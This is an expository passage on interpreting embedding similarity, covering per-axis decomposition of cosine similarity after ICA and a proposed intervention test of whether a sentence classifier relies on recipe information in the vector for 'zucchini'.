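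A researcher can also split the cosine into contributions from each axis, since for vectors of length 1 it is a sum of one product per coordinate. This split is of little use on the original axes, because they are arbitrary. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) first use independent component analysis to find axes with recognisable themes. Each product then measures how much of one theme the two items share, and the researchers derive a statistical test for which axes matter. Because the analysis also whitens the space, the cosine of the transformed vectors may differ from the original one.

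Neither approach shows whether a model uses the property. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether their interpretations affect what the models do.

Suppose a trained classifier assigns newspaper sentences to sections, and the neighbours of *zucchini* suggest that its vector contains something about recipes. To test whether the classifier relies on that information, a researcher could find the direction that best separates recipe words from other words of similar frequency. Keeping the classifier's weights fixed, the researcher would move *zucchini* along this direction until it is no closer to the recipe words than an average word is, then check whether the classifier still assigns the sentence to the food section. Moving the vector equally far in random directions would show how much a change of that size affects the classifier regardless of direction. The test sentences should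 contain no other clue, such as *oven*, because the classifier could then give the right answer without using *zucchini*.
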